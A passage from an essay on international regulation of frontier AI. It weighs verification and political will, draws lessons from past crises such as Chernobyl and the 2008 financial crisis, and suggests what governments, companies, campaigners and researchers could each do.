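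States can reach an agreement without verification, but they need it to rely on one another's compliance. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no verification, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme.

For a regulator with authority over frontier AI, the two hardest requirements are therefore that the leading powers see a danger to themselves and that they can check one another at a price they will pay. Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading powers come to share a sense of danger during the next few years, and a separate 40% chance that usable verification exists by then. The chance of having both is

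0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

A serious crisis might raise the chance of shared concern from 30% to 70%. The chance of having both shared concern and usable verification would then be 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, or 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 if research had meanwhile doubled the chance of usable verification. The crisis adds 16 percentage points without the extra research and 32 with it. This calculation treats the two chances as independent, although a real crisis could make governments either readier to accept inspectors or more secretive. Even so, the calculation shows why people have a particular reason to fund verification first if they expect a crisis to create political will.

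When a necessary condition is missing, a push for the complete regulator is unlikely to succeed immediately, but a narrower campaign can still be useful. People could campaign for a joint trial of monitoring devices or adequate staff for the incident channel, either of which would address what is missing. These campaigns also risk less, because a government that refuses a trial has not publicly rejected an international regulator.

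### Do crises produce good institutions?

The Chernobyl accident is an encouraging case. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Sweden had detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, states adopted one treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident. The duty to notify was also narrow, and after Chernobyl every government could see its value.

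After the Chernobyl explosion, states quickly agreed to share information, for which texts already existed. They took much longer to agree on how governments should run their own nuclear industries to prevent accidents. They did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the explosion, and it relies on members to report on their own plants and review one another's reports. The American and Chinese incident channel fits the pattern of quick agreement on sharing information.

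Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and it set up a committee to monitor compliance. The resolution did not define terrorism, so governments could decide whom to treat as terrorists, and some used broad terrorism laws against peaceful opponents. If an emergency rule against "dangerous AI" also left its key term undefined, a government might use it to suppress foreign competitors or open-source developers.

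After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in London in April 2009 turned the Financial Stability Forum, an existing group of regulators, into the Financial Stability Board. They gave the board more members and a wider mandate, but not the power to bind states. Using an existing group let the board start quickly, but the board also inherited the group's preference for advice and coordination.

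In all three cases, governments used what was already available. They produced something workable within about a year when they had prepared texts or an experienced organisation, but where a basic definition was missing, acting quickly made its absence more harmful. Three cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to a good institution, and after many disasters states agreed on nothing. But these three give more reason to prepare specific texts in advance than to wait for a crisis to generate ideas.

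Guterres similarly preferred a well-prepared summit "at the right moment" to an immediate one. Liao was blunter about military AI, telling VOA, "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price." Neither remark is an argument for doing nothing in the meantime.

### How the answer differs for different actors

A government such as Norway's or Finland's risks little by supporting an international body, because it has no frontier AI company to protect and has already asked for such a body. It could now turn that vague request into a short draft and find a host for talks. It could also try to win over Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which would bring the coalition more expertise and a stronger position in the chip supply chain. Either step would add much more than another declaration with more signatures.

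The American and Chinese governments are in a different position because one of the missing conditions is a change in their own views. Either could make a later agreement more likely, without supporting a regulator today, by stating what evidence of danger would change its policy or what inspections it might accept in return for equal access to the other's facilities. This will probably be easier before either has a decisive lead.

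A **company** has to show that it would accept the limits it recommends. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, according to RMF24. That promise is more credible if outsiders can check it. A company that let evaluators from several countries examine its models would help show how much secrecy companies actually lose through inspection. It would also give governments practical experience with inspection.

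Company leaders can influence rivals too. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that humanity might lose control of systems far more capable than people, although Mark Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. Such warnings may help persuade officials who distrust campaigners, but they will be less persuasive if the company also lobbies against testing laws at home.

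In late 2026, a **campaign group** no longer needs to get leaders' attention. They already talk about AI at the UN, so a precise demand to a legislature or ministry will probably achieve more than another general warning. Aguirre and Spielkamp both aimed their requests mainly at national governments. That is sensible while Washington rejects a global body, because campaigners can still win laws that give a future inspectorate access. A group that wants a regulator could also prepare a narrow text for the kind of incident it thinks most likely, then release it within days if the incident happens.

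Groups that see no later opportunity may still reasonably campaign for the full regulator now, despite the poor odds. But they should be candid that this is a gamble, because if the United States and China both refuse the proposal, more cautious advocates could find it harder to revive.

**Researchers** can improve the conditions without first deciding whether they favour a regulator. They can define what counts as a serious incident, test whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run, or measure how often an evaluator would wrongly declare a model dangerous. They also need to publish disappointing results, because a government that signs an agreement based on an exaggerated verification method may not trust the next one. The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and if it campaigned for an agency, governments that oppose one would have a reason to dismiss its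 evidence.
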